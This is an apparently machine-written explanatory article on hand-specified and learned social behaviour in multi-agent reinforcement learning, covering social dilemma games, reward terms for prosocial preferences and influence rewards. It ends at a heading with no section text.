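# Learned and hand-specified social behaviour in multi-agent reinforcement learning

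## What it means to specify or to learn social behaviour

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents share an environment and each adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase its reward. An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps its observations to its next action. Its partners are all the other agents in the environment, whether human or artificial, allied or rival. An agent's behaviour is social when it depends on what its partners do or changes what happens to them. A designer can specify this behaviour by hand or let the agent learn it, and most systems mix the two.

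Suppose two agents are looking for a way through a building, and one sees the other walk up to a door and turn back. A designer could script the agent to treat any door where its partner turns back as locked and take another route. The designer has then decided which observation matters, what it means and what to do about it. Alternatively, the designer could give the agents only a view of the corridor and a reward for reaching the exit, and train them over many thousands of episodes in which some doors are locked. If partners mostly turn back at locked doors, agents that respond by taking another route reach the exit sooner, and training makes that response more likely. Turning back has then become a social cue, an observable feature of a partner that carries useful information.

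The script fails when the partner turned back for a reason other than a locked door. The learned policy can also fail, because it may depend on something that merely accompanied locked doors in training, such as the partner's colour. If an agent competently pursues something that only coincided with the intended goal in training, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

### The Markov game

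The usual mathematical model for such a situation is the partially observable Markov game. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define it for $N$ agents. The environment has a set of states, and a state $s$ records everything about the world at one moment, including the position of every agent and the condition of every door. Agent $i$ does not see the state. An observation function gives it a partial view, $o^i = O(s,i)$, which in their experiments was a small window of 15 by 15 pixels. All agents choose their actions $a^1,\dots,a^N$ at the same time, and a transition function turns the state and the joint action into probabilities for the next state. Each agent receives its own reward, $r^i(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$. Its policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action for a given observation, and learning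 aims to maximize the expected discounted return:

$$V^i=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r^i_0+\gamma\,r^i_1+\gamma^2 r^i_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is the reward that agent $i$ receives at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses 0.99 by default. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1 per cent as much.

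Partners appear in these formulas only through their actions, which affect the next state and everyone's reward. Nothing in the return identifies a partner as an agent with its own aims. Leibo and colleagues had each learner treat the other as a part of the environment that keeps changing because the other is learning too. The partial view also explains why social cues are useful. An agent that could see the lock would gain nothing from watching its partner turn back.

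### How training strengthens rewarded actions

Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with a policy-gradient method. The agent plays for a short stretch, drawing each action at random according to the probabilities in its current policy. Alongside the policy, the network produces an estimate of how much return to expect from the present situation. After $k$ steps the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that actually came in, adds the discounted estimate for the situation the agent has reached, and subtracts the estimate for the situation it started from. The result is the advantage, $A$, which is positive if things went better than expected. The network's weights $\theta$ then move along

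$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\,A$$

The gradient points towards weights that make the chosen action more probable, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the step. An action that turned out better than expected becomes more likely in situations that the network represents similarly, and one that turned out worse becomes less likely.

In the building, an agent that has just watched its partner turn back will sometimes continue to the door and sometimes, by chance, take the side corridor. Over many episodes, the agent reaches the exit sooner through the side corridor, so the update raises the probability of taking it. The update can only strengthen actions the agent has already tried. It also links actions poorly to consequences that come much later, and it does not separate the feature that caused a success from one that happened to be in view.

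### Four places to put social content

A designer can put social content into the policy itself, the observations, the reward, or the training partners and environments.

The most direct way to specify social behaviour is to write it into the policy. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around shared resources, uses a hand-crafted greedy policy as a point of comparison for other agents. This policy eats apples as soon as it can, and its behaviour does not change with experience.

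Designers' choices about what agents observe are easier to overlook. In the games of Leibo and colleagues, every player appears blue in its own view, light blue to a teammate and red to an opponent, so no agent has to work out who is on its side. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a large collection of multi-agent test games, includes one in which a player carries a visible mark after another player has punished it. The designers chose to make the punishment visible and left agents to learn what to do when they see the mark.

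Designers can also use the reward to encourage social behaviour. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only while agents keep a river clean. The paper reports that agents took much longer to learn to clean without a direct reward for it, so its experiments include a small one. A reward that the designer adds to the environment's own is called an intrinsic reward. Other intrinsic rewards express a preference for fairness or for the welfare of partners.

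Partners and environments shape behaviour even when the learning rule and the reward stay the same. In Gathering, a game by Leibo and colleagues, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. Agents fired more often when they trained with scarce apples and long removals than when they trained with plentiful apples and short removals. Whoever set the regrowth rate therefore influenced how aggressive the agents became without specifying aggression directly. The choice of partners also affects behaviour, so Agapiou and colleagues test agents with held-out partners, which the agents never met in training.

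"Learned" and "hand-specified" are matters of degree. Melting Pot includes test partners called "puppets", which combine a trained network with a few lines of hand-written code. The network learned several basic behaviours through rewards for different events in the game, and the code uses if-then rules to choose which behaviour to run. One puppet, for example, learned how to clean the river but follows a hand-written rule to clean only when other players are cleaning. A designer may shape an agent's behaviour just as much without scripted rules, by showing it its opponents in red and giving it a bonus for cleaning.

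Experimenters have sometimes built the same social content both by hand and through learning. The agents in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) imitate how nice their partner is. In one version, niceness is a hand-chosen measure, which in Cleanup equals 1 if an action removes waste from the river and 0 otherwise. In the other, a network learns the measure. Both kinds of imitator led a learning partner to clean. Learning the measure removes the need for someone who already knows what counts as nice in this particular game, though the idea of imitating niceness still comes from the designer.

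Any method can usefully be described by which of the four places the designer has fixed and what that leaves for agents to learn from experience. In the building example, a designer who wants agents to take account of their partners without scripting the detour could draw an arrow on each partner to show its heading, add a reward for following partners who know the way, or train only with partners who can see the locks. Each choice leaves a different part of the response to be learned, and each can fail in a different way when agents meet new partners.

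### Kinds of behavioural feedback

The agent learns whatever the designer leaves open from behavioural feedback, meaning the consequences and reactions its behaviour brings. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a review mostly of agents built on language models, sorts this feedback by whether it comes from self-play, other agents or humans. Sorting by the kind of signal is more helpful for tracing what an agent learns, because one partner can send several kinds.

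Task reward is what the environment gives an agent for the task itself, such as collecting an apple or reaching an exit. Partners' reactions usually carry no reward of their own, but they matter because they change how much reward the agent can get later. For example, the niceness imitators clean more when the learner cleans, so more apples grow, and cleaning comes to increase the learner's reward even if it is rewarded only for its own apples.

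A sanction is a visible penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a breach of a group's rule. In the games of Hughes and colleagues, any agent can fire a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The designers fixed those amounts, but the agents' policies determine who gets fined and for what. Agents can also use a beam for reasons other than punishment. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* explains that agents in Gathering learn to tag each other when apples run short because it gives them time alone with the fruit, so a hit there is no sign that the victim broke a rule.

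People watch what an agent did and score it, or say which of two behaviours they prefer, and training turns their answers into reward. This feedback can encourage behaviour that the environment does not reward, such as not offering unwanted help. Its quality is limited by what the judges notice.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the evidence on learned social behaviour comes from games in which agents guided by task reward alone end up with poor outcomes. These games derive from the prisoner's dilemma. In DeepMind's version, two suspects each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, both serve longer than if they had stayed silent.

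Leibo and colleagues objected that real dilemmas rarely come down to a single choice between two moves. People cooperate over time and by degrees, with a partial view of what others are doing, and they first have to learn how. A sequential social dilemma is a game extended in space and time in which each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. For the formal version, let $R_c(\ell)$ and $R_d(\ell)$ be the average returns of cooperators and defectors when $\ell$ of the $N$ agents cooperate. Hughes and colleagues require the following:

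- Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$.
- Everyone cooperating beats being a cooperator among defectors: $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$.
- Defecting pays more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

The definition asks for somewhat less than the informal description, since either temptation is enough.

Cleanup is a public goods game, in which one agent's work benefits all. Each apple is worth 1 point. As waste builds up in the river that feeds the apple field, apples grow more slowly, and once it covers 40 per cent of the river, none grow. Agents can clear the waste with a cleaning beam, but the river is away from the field, so an agent that is cleaning is not eating apples. Each episode begins with the river already too dirty for apples to grow.

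In Harvest, agents collect apples from a shared supply that they can use up. Apples grow back faster where other apples remain nearby. In Hughes and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows an apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if three or more apples are nearby and 0.005 if only one is, so the average wait is 20 steps in the first case and 200 in the second. A spot with no apples nearby never regrows one. Agents earn one point for each apple, including the last one in a patch, but taking that one stops the patch from growing back.

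Selfish learners do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared agents that each received their own reward with agents that all received a common one. In Cleanup, the selfish agents' mean return was 0, compared with 970 under common reward. In an open version of Harvest, it was 67, compared with 420.

Incentives account for much of the gap in Harvest. The agent that picks an apple gets the whole reward, while slower regrowth hurts every agent. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, added selfish agents to Harvest one at a time and found that groups of two to four kept the apples growing, whereas groups of five to seven stripped them. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the damage it does. Delay adds to the problem because the agent gets the apple at once but the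 patch goes bare much later, so discounting reduces the weight of the loss and chance events make it harder to trace to the picking.

The score of zero in Cleanup probably reflects both free-riding and a failure to discover that cleaning is worthwhile. In SocialJax, apples start growing only when at least three agents cooperate, so an agent that tries cleaning alone sees no result. Willis and colleagues started their agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest. In one recording, three of their selfish agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples stopped. That group under-provided the public good but still had apples to harvest. A method that raises the score from zero may therefore be reducing free-riding or improving exploration.

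The incentive to defect also varies between versions. Guo and colleagues identified it as fear in SocialJax's open Harvest, where an agent does better by cooperating if all its partners cooperate. In Willis and colleagues' version, an agent did better by defecting whatever the others did. Defection is bad for the group in both versions. In the payoff comparisons in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everyone defects.

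More capable agents have the same problem. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues tested eight recent language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, on variants of both games with hidden rules. The models received text descriptions of their surroundings and kept notes over five trials, so they could reason about the dilemma explicitly rather than learn through gradient updates. In teams of five copies of the same model, most models left the cleaning to fewer and fewer agents over the trials. One agent noted, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." In Harvest, every team exhausted its orchard, and only Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol clearly outscored the greedy script. Claude Opus 5.5 made its orchard last longest, but from the third trial almost all its agents concluded that restraint was not worthwhile because the others would take the apples anyway. The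 test covered only three configurations per game, and the agents could not talk to one another.

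## Writing social preferences into the reward

If a designer expects task reward alone to produce selfish agents but does not want to script their behaviour, they can add a term to the reward and let the agents learn the policy. The term may penalize a particular breach of manners, such as passing someone on the wrong side, or make an agent's reward depend on how its partners fare. Economists and psychologists call concern for other people's outcomes a social preference, and much of the work on artificial agents borrows their formulas.

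### A penalty for passing on the wrong side

Two people who meet head-on in a corridor can keep right or keep left, as long as both follow the same convention. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem for robots that drive among pedestrians. Pedestrians vary so much that rules for when and how far to step aside are hard to write, but a breach of the convention is easy to describe. The researchers therefore penalized breaches and let the robot learn the manoeuvre.

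The researchers first studied simulated robots without the penalty. The robots earned reward for reaching their goals quickly and lost reward for collisions. Each could see the others' positions, velocities and sizes, but not their goals. Two identical robots that had to swap places passed each other on the right, even when one started slightly off-centre. Two robots of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. A network that the researchers trained with up to four robots favoured passing on the right by 90 to 10, but it also favoured overtaking on the right by 63 to 37, whereas people who keep right overtake on the left.

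These conventions appeared because robots that agree on a side get past each other sooner. But the mirror image of any convention is just as fast, so the reward does not favour the human one. Which convention emerges depends largely on the network's initial weights and the random training cases. A robot in a corridor full of people has to follow the convention they already use, which differs between countries.

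A robot is penalised whenever another robot is in a zone that would be empty if the norm were being followed. For passing on the right, the penalty applies if the robot is more than 3 metres from its goal and an oncoming robot is 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. By moving right early, the robot keeps the other on its left and avoids the penalty. Similar zones cover crossing and overtaking. Shrinking the zones by 30 per cent lengthened training from 700 episodes to 1,250 but barely changed the final behaviour, so the boundaries can be rough. Random steps rarely take a robot to the other side of an encounter, so the researchers mirrored some of the training paths. Without this, policies could still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes.

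In tests with two robots, the policy with the right-handed penalty followed the norm in 98 per cent of passing cases, 85 per cent of crossings and 83 per cent of overtakings. With four robots, the figures fell to 88, 71 and 70 per cent. The average delay compared with driving straight to the goal rose from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds in the two-robot tests. Chen and colleagues then ran the policy on a real vehicle at walking pace in a university building. About ten people a minute came within 2 metres of it, and the safety driver never had to intervene in ten runs. They report that the vehicle generally kept to the norms, but did not count breaches around people as they had in simulation. Later work listed in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of deep reinforcement learning methods, adds risk maps, predictions of human paths and large language models.

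A norm penalty suits cases in which the designer knows which behaviour to penalize, but this may be unclear in an unfamiliar game. A social preference avoids that problem because it depends only on what each agent earns, so a designer can apply the same formula to cleaning a river and to leaving an apple unpicked.

### Counting a partner's reward

The simplest social preference is a weighted sum. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give agent $i$, with partner $j$, the utility

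$$U_i=(1-\alpha)R_i+\alpha R_j$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two agents' rewards, and $\alpha$ is the agent's level of prosociality. An agent with $\alpha=0$ is selfish, one with $\alpha=0.5$ counts both rewards equally, and one with $\alpha=1$ ignores its own reward.

They tested the idea in the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose to hunt a stag or to forage. In their version, each player receives 2 if both hunt, a forager always receives 1, and a player who hunts alone receives some lower amount $g$. When both hunt, neither gains by switching, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Neither gains by switching when both forage either, and learners tend to settle on foraging when $g$ is low, because early in training they cannot rely on each other to hunt.

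Suppose $g=-2$. A selfish agent does better by hunting only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability at least 0.75. For an agent with $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.375, because if it forages while its partner hunts alone, it now counts half of the partner's loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's $\alpha$ widens the range of starting beliefs from which learning leads to joint hunting.

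Their experiments compared agents with $\alpha=0$ and $\alpha=0.5$. In the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. With five agents, the effect of a single prosocial agent depended on who played with whom. It greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt when it was in the centre and the other four played only with it, but it had little effect when all five played with one another. In another game, where the payoff depended on the lowest effort made by any player, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial.

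The researchers also built grid games in which agents had to learn to move as well as to cooperate. In one, called Harvest (not the orchard game of the same name), a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. Making one agent prosocial improved the outcome in Harvest but did little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, where the stag runs towards the nearest agent. The stag usually hurt that agent before its partner happened to reach the stag, so the agent learned to stay away.

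The weighted sum is riskier in a true dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player with $\alpha=0.5$ minimizes the average of the two prison sentences. If the other player testifies, staying silent gives the prosocial player three years and its partner none, an average of 1.5, while testifying gives them two years each. The prosocial player therefore stays silent, and its selfish partner goes free.

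In biology, inclusive fitness counts an animal's effect on its relatives' reproduction in proportion to how closely they are related. A reward built on this idea would give each partner its own $\alpha$ based on relatedness. The designer would still have to decide what makes two artificial agents relatives, since nothing in the environment determines this.

### Envy and guilt

People often care about how their own share compares with other people's, and not only about the total. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt described this as inequity aversion, and Hughes and colleagues adapted their formula for learning agents:

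$$U_i=r_i-\alpha_i E_i-\beta_i G_i$$

Here $E_i$ is the average amount by which agent $i$'s $N-1$ partners are ahead of it, counting partners that are not ahead as zero. $G_i$ is the average amount by which agent $i$ is ahead of its partners, counting partners that are not behind as zero.

The weight $\alpha_i$ sets how much an agent loses by earning less than others, and $\beta_i$ sets how much it loses by earning more. This $\alpha_i$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the weighted sum. The two terms are usually called envy and guilt, though they are only amounts subtracted from the reward.

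Take three agents with rewards of 4, 1 and 1, an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. These are the weights that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results in a search over values. The first agent is ahead of each partner by 3, so its utility is

$$4-\frac{0.05}{2}(3+3)=3.85$$

Each of the others is behind one partner by 3 and level with the other:

$$1-\frac{5}{2}(3+0)=-6.5$$

The difference between these results explains why envy can lead to punishment. Suppose one of the poorer agents fires the fining beam at the richest, losing 1 point to take away 50. The rewards become −46 for the richest agent, 0 for the agent that fired and 1 for the third. The agent that fired has a lower reward than before, but its utility rises from −6.5 to −3.65.

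In Cleanup and Harvest, agents eat at different moments, so comparing rewards at a single step would mostly show who has just swallowed an apple. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j^t=\gamma\lambda\,e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t$$

Here $e_j^t$ is agent $j$'s smoothed reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ sets how fast past rewards fade. Each agent also observes everyone's smoothed rewards. Smoothing greatly increases the effect of a guilt weight of 0.05. If 97.5 per cent of the total carries over at each step, one apple adds 40 to the sum of an agent's smoothed rewards over all later steps. An agent that stays ahead of everyone by that apple loses $0.05\times40=2$ points to guilt before discounting, twice what the apple was worth.

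The experiments put five agents in each game and gave them either envy or guilt. In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents divided the work, with two of them consistently clearing large amounts of waste, and the group's return rose well above that of selfish learners, but envy did not help. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped much more, even when only one agent in five was envious. That agent fined the others for taking too much, and they learned to hold back. The fines cancelled a large part of the group's gain.

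Cleaning quickly relieves an agent's guilt because it creates apples for others to eat. In Harvest, an agent has to hold back instead, and how much that helps its partners depends on the constantly changing arrangement of apples. A fine is easier to learn from because it arrives at the moment of overconsumption. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the added reward, the benefit disappeared for both terms. Inequity aversion therefore helps partly by bringing forward the consequences of a selfish act.

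### Aiming for a particular split

Social value orientation, a measure from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the division as an angle:

$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),\qquad U_i=r_i-w\,\lvert\theta_i^{\mathrm{SVO}}-\theta\rvert$$

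The average reward of the other agents is $\bar r_{-i}$, the agent's target angle is $\theta_i^{\mathrm{SVO}}$, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target. An agent with a target of 0° aims to have all the reward itself, 45° means equal shares, and 90° means everything goes to the others. With rewards of 4, 1 and 1, the first agent's angle is about 14° and the other two have angles of about 68°. Doubling all three rewards would leave the angles unchanged, because they depend only on how the reward is split. The utility also includes $r_i$, so agents still benefit from getting more apples.

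McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. All agents in some populations had the same target angle, while in other populations the angles varied around a chosen mean. The table gives the average total return and, in brackets, a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

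| Target angles | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Populations of only altruists earned a lot of reward but shared it unequally. Even if every agent tries to leave the apples to others, some agents still have to eat them. Most agents settled into helping, and a few specialized in eating. Agents kept these roles whichever partners they met, so they had not learned to respond to their group.

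McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity prevents this problem. Mixed populations had higher median returns in both games, but the comparison does not separate the effect of diversity from that of the average target. No uniform population had a target of 75°, the mean of the best mixed populations. At 45°, where the means match, mixing made little difference to the total return. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup. The evidence therefore supports a high average target more strongly than it supports diversity.

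The preference produced recognizable social behaviour. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher target angles more often spared the last apple in a patch, kept further from others while harvesting, and cleaned more of the river. They also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view, whereas a selfish agent has little reason to go until the apples run out. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) examines the link between varied preferences and varied policies. This link matters because learning to respond to a wide range of partners may prepare an agent for ones it has never met.

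### Access to other agents' rewards

All three formulas need the partners' rewards as an input. A simulator can supply them, but a robot cannot directly observe how much a pedestrian values an unobstructed path, and rival car manufacturers have no reason to disclose their cars' objectives.

In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*, Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) compared agents with a social value orientation, which receive everyone's rewards, with agents whose intrinsic reward comes only from what they observe. Some of the latter had a curiosity reward for reaching situations that their own model predicted wrongly, and others were rewarded for influencing their partners' actions. In Cleanup, a mixed population with social value orientations did best by a wide margin, and the agents without access to others' rewards did only slightly better than selfish learners. Like the best population,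 curious populations divided into three agents that mostly cleaned and two that mostly ate, but they did these jobs less well.

In Harvest, the same methods performed about equally well. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the game, in which they think everyone has an incentive to harvest sustainably. This is hard to reconcile with payoff comparisons by other researchers, who found incentives to defect. Short training may partly explain both results. Xiang and colleagues trained the agents for at most a million steps, then picked the best of up to 200 checkpoints for each method and evaluated it over five episodes. The gap in Cleanup may therefore partly reflect how fast the agents learn. The methods also differ in many ways besides their access to rewards.

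*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the preference the same and changing only the source of the rewards. Each agent trains a model to predict its own reward from its observation, action and next observation, then applies the model to another agent's observations and actions. An agent that has eaten apples can estimate what an apple is worth to a partner it sees eating one. These estimates replace the other agent's true rewards in the weighted sum, inequity aversion or social value orientation.

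They also changed how the preference enters learning. One method adds the social term to the agent's reward, as usual. The other leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage, the number that determines whether an action becomes more or less likely. Under the weighted-sum preference, an action gets extra credit when the other agents do better than expected, based on the agent's own reward model and value estimates.

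The clearest test was Escape Room. With five agents, three must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, before the other two can leave through a door and earn 10 points each. Selfish learners never pull the lever and earn nothing. The best self-referenced agents reached the maximum of 17 points, as did agents with access to the true rewards.

In Cleanup, some self-referenced agents did better than their counterparts with true rewards. An inequity-averse agent that compares only past rewards treats a partner that has just been cleaning as poor, even though apples are about to grow for it. Mohamed and colleagues corrected this by adding an estimate of what the agent would expect to earn from its partner's position. With this look-ahead, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. Agents that added their partners' true rewards to their own had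 the highest total return, about 1,530, but in those groups the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. The fairer groups earned about 12 per cent less in total.

In Harvest, the best self-referenced agents earned twice as much as selfish learners but still less than agents with the true rewards. The reward model worked less well there, partly because the large penalty for being hit by the beam dominated what it learned.

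The method still needs privileged information. During training, each agent receives all the other agents' observations and actions, and in the main experiments it sees the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited the view to a 15-by-15 window, inequity aversion with the look-ahead failed, because the agents estimated their partners' prospects from different parts of the map and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Agents that used the weighted sum to adjust the advantage kept cooperating.

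Partners may also value things differently. The researchers tested this in Cleanup by making an apple worth 2 points to two of the five agents. The self-referenced agents, which judged everyone by their own valuation, still shared the returns more evenly than agents with access to the true rewards. The disagreement was mild, since all the agents still valued apples. A partner with entirely different goals would be much harder to judge from one's own experience.

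### Choosing the weights

A reward that includes a formula for fairness also needs a weight that sets how much fairness counts compared with the task. Researchers usually choose it by trying many values and keeping those that give the best results. McKee and colleagues used $w=0.2$ in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. Xiang and colleagues found that their mixed populations did best with an average target angle of 75° in Cleanup and 15° in Harvest, close to opposite ends of the scale. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their weights separately for each game and group size. An agent that needs a new search in every environment has not acquired a general social disposition, and such a search is impossible where failed trials hurt people.

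Mehta and Shah (2026, *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*) proposed measuring the guilt weight in people instead. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their own happiness. They estimated how much more a partner's bad outcome lowered participants' happiness when the participants had made the choice than when the partner had. This difference, 1.118, became the guilt weight for two agents playing a similar game. Whenever an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent lost 1.118 times the shortfall.

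These agents chose the safe option 45.9 per cent of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4 per cent. Agents with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 chose it 10.1, 15.0 and 39.8 per cent of the time.

The match is weak evidence that the measurement found the right weight. The estimate has a standard error of 7.39, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −13 to 16, which includes weights that would reward harming the partner. The estimate is also in points of happiness per bad outcome, whereas the agents' penalty multiplies a shortfall in payment, and the method doesn't convert between the two. Mehta and Shah also trained each version from only one random seed. The title calls the weight "neurally grounded" because an earlier study of the same participants linked the effect to a brain region, but the estimate itself uses only choices, outcomes and ratings. The proposal to fit a social weight to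 people's behaviour is still worth testing with a larger dataset and a conversion between happiness and payment.

The weights can also be evolved instead of chosen by hand. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) replaces the written formula with a small neural network that turns everyone's recent or expected rewards into an intrinsic reward. Five agents share one reward network during an episode of Cleanup or Harvest, but each has its own policy. The policies learn by reinforcement from the modified reward. Over a longer period, slightly and randomly altered copies of the reward networks that do well replace those that do badly.

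If each agent had its own reward network and met others at random, selection would favour networks that helped their own agent earn more, and evolutionary theory predicts that altruism would not emerge. Wang and colleagues therefore score policies by what each agent earns for itself, but score reward networks by what the whole group earns. A reward network that makes agents clean can then survive even though agents collect fewer apples while cleaning. Each network is also used with changing sets of policies, which discourages it from adapting to the quirks of a few agents. Wang and colleagues report that this method resolved both dilemmas without a handcrafted preference.

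Evolution finds the weights, but the designer still chooses to give the network other agents' rewards and to select for the group's total reward. That total can be high even when rewards are divided very unequally, as McKee and colleagues' altruists showed. Evolution also requires many generations of failed groups, so it is an option mainly for simulations.

### Selfish partners

Agents with social preferences usually train with others that have them too, but a partner without such preferences can exploit them. Guilt worked in Cleanup only when the whole group was guilty, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". If four agents clean to reduce the gap between themselves and the others, a selfish fifth can spend the whole episode eating. Agents remain exploitable in this way even if they estimate rewards instead of observing them, or if the weight on the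 preference is measured better.

Envy offers some protection, since an envious agent gains by fining a partner that gets ahead. However, the agent gains even when the partner got ahead by luck, and fines can harm the group more than the original offence. In Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards either almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and their average total return was −1,935.

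Another option is to control which agents play together. In some of their experiments, Wang and colleagues ranked agents by their recent cooperation and grouped similar agents, so that agents that cleaned played with each other and defectors could exploit only other defectors. This requires a reliable record of each agent's cooperation and someone with the power to arrange the groups, both of which an agent working among strangers lacks.

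Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend conditional cooperation when a partner might exploit an agent. The imitators of niceness described earlier cooperate conditionally by matching their cleaning to their partner's. A fixed social preference gives an agent no reason to treat partners who help differently from those who don't. With $\alpha=0.5$, a partner's apple adds the same amount to the agent's reward whether or not the partner helped to grow it.

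## Rewarding agents for affecting what others do

An agent can usually see what its partners do, even when it cannot see their rewards. A designer can therefore reward an agent for changing its partners' behaviour without specifying how it should do so. Natasha Jaques and colleagues tried this in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Some of their agents began to signal where food was, although the influence reward was not defined in terms of food or signals.

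### The influence reward

The reward depends on how differently a partner would have responded if the agent had done something else. Suppose agent $k$ has just acted and partner $j$ is about to respond. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the probabilities of the partner's possible actions, given what the agent actually did.
2. Replace the agent's action with alternatives, keeping the partner's view and memory the same, and find the partner's probabilities for each one.
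3. Average these probabilities, weighting each alternative by how likely the agent was to choose it. This gives the partner's behaviour if it took no account of the agent.
4. Reward the agent for the difference between the actual response and the average one.

For several partners, the differences add up:

$$c_t^k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(a_t^j\mid a_t^k,s_t^j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{\tilde a^k}p(a_t^j\mid \tilde a^k,s_t^j)\,p(\tilde a^k\mid s_t^j)\right]$$

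Here $\tilde a^k$ is an alternative action and $s_t^j$ is the partner's view. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, measured in nats, is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The agent's full reward is $\alpha e_t^k+\beta c_t^k$, where $e_t^k$ is the reward from the environment and the designer chooses the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

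For example, a partner at a junction turns left with probability 0.9 if the agent moves and 0.3 if it stays still. If the agent moves half the time, the average is 0.6. Moving then earns

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.23 \text{ nats}$$

and staying still earns

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}\approx 0.18 \text{ nats}$$

The agent's average reward is about 0.21 nats. This average is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action tells an observer about the other:

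$$I(A^k;A^j\mid z)=\sum_{a^k}p(a^k\mid z)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(a^j\mid a^k,z)\,\|\,p(a^j\mid z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is the partner's view and memory. Jaques and colleagues reward the divergence for each action instead of the average, because the agent can then more easily learn which of its actions had an effect.

The reward also depends on how often the agent takes each action. If it moved 90 per cent of the time, the partner's average probability of turning left would be 0.84. Moving would earn only 0.015 nats and staying still would earn 0.72, so the agent's average reward would fall to about 0.09 nats. The reward therefore favours agents that vary their behaviour in ways their partners respond to. It is the same whether the partner turns left to reach an apple or to get out of the agent's way.

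### Three experiments

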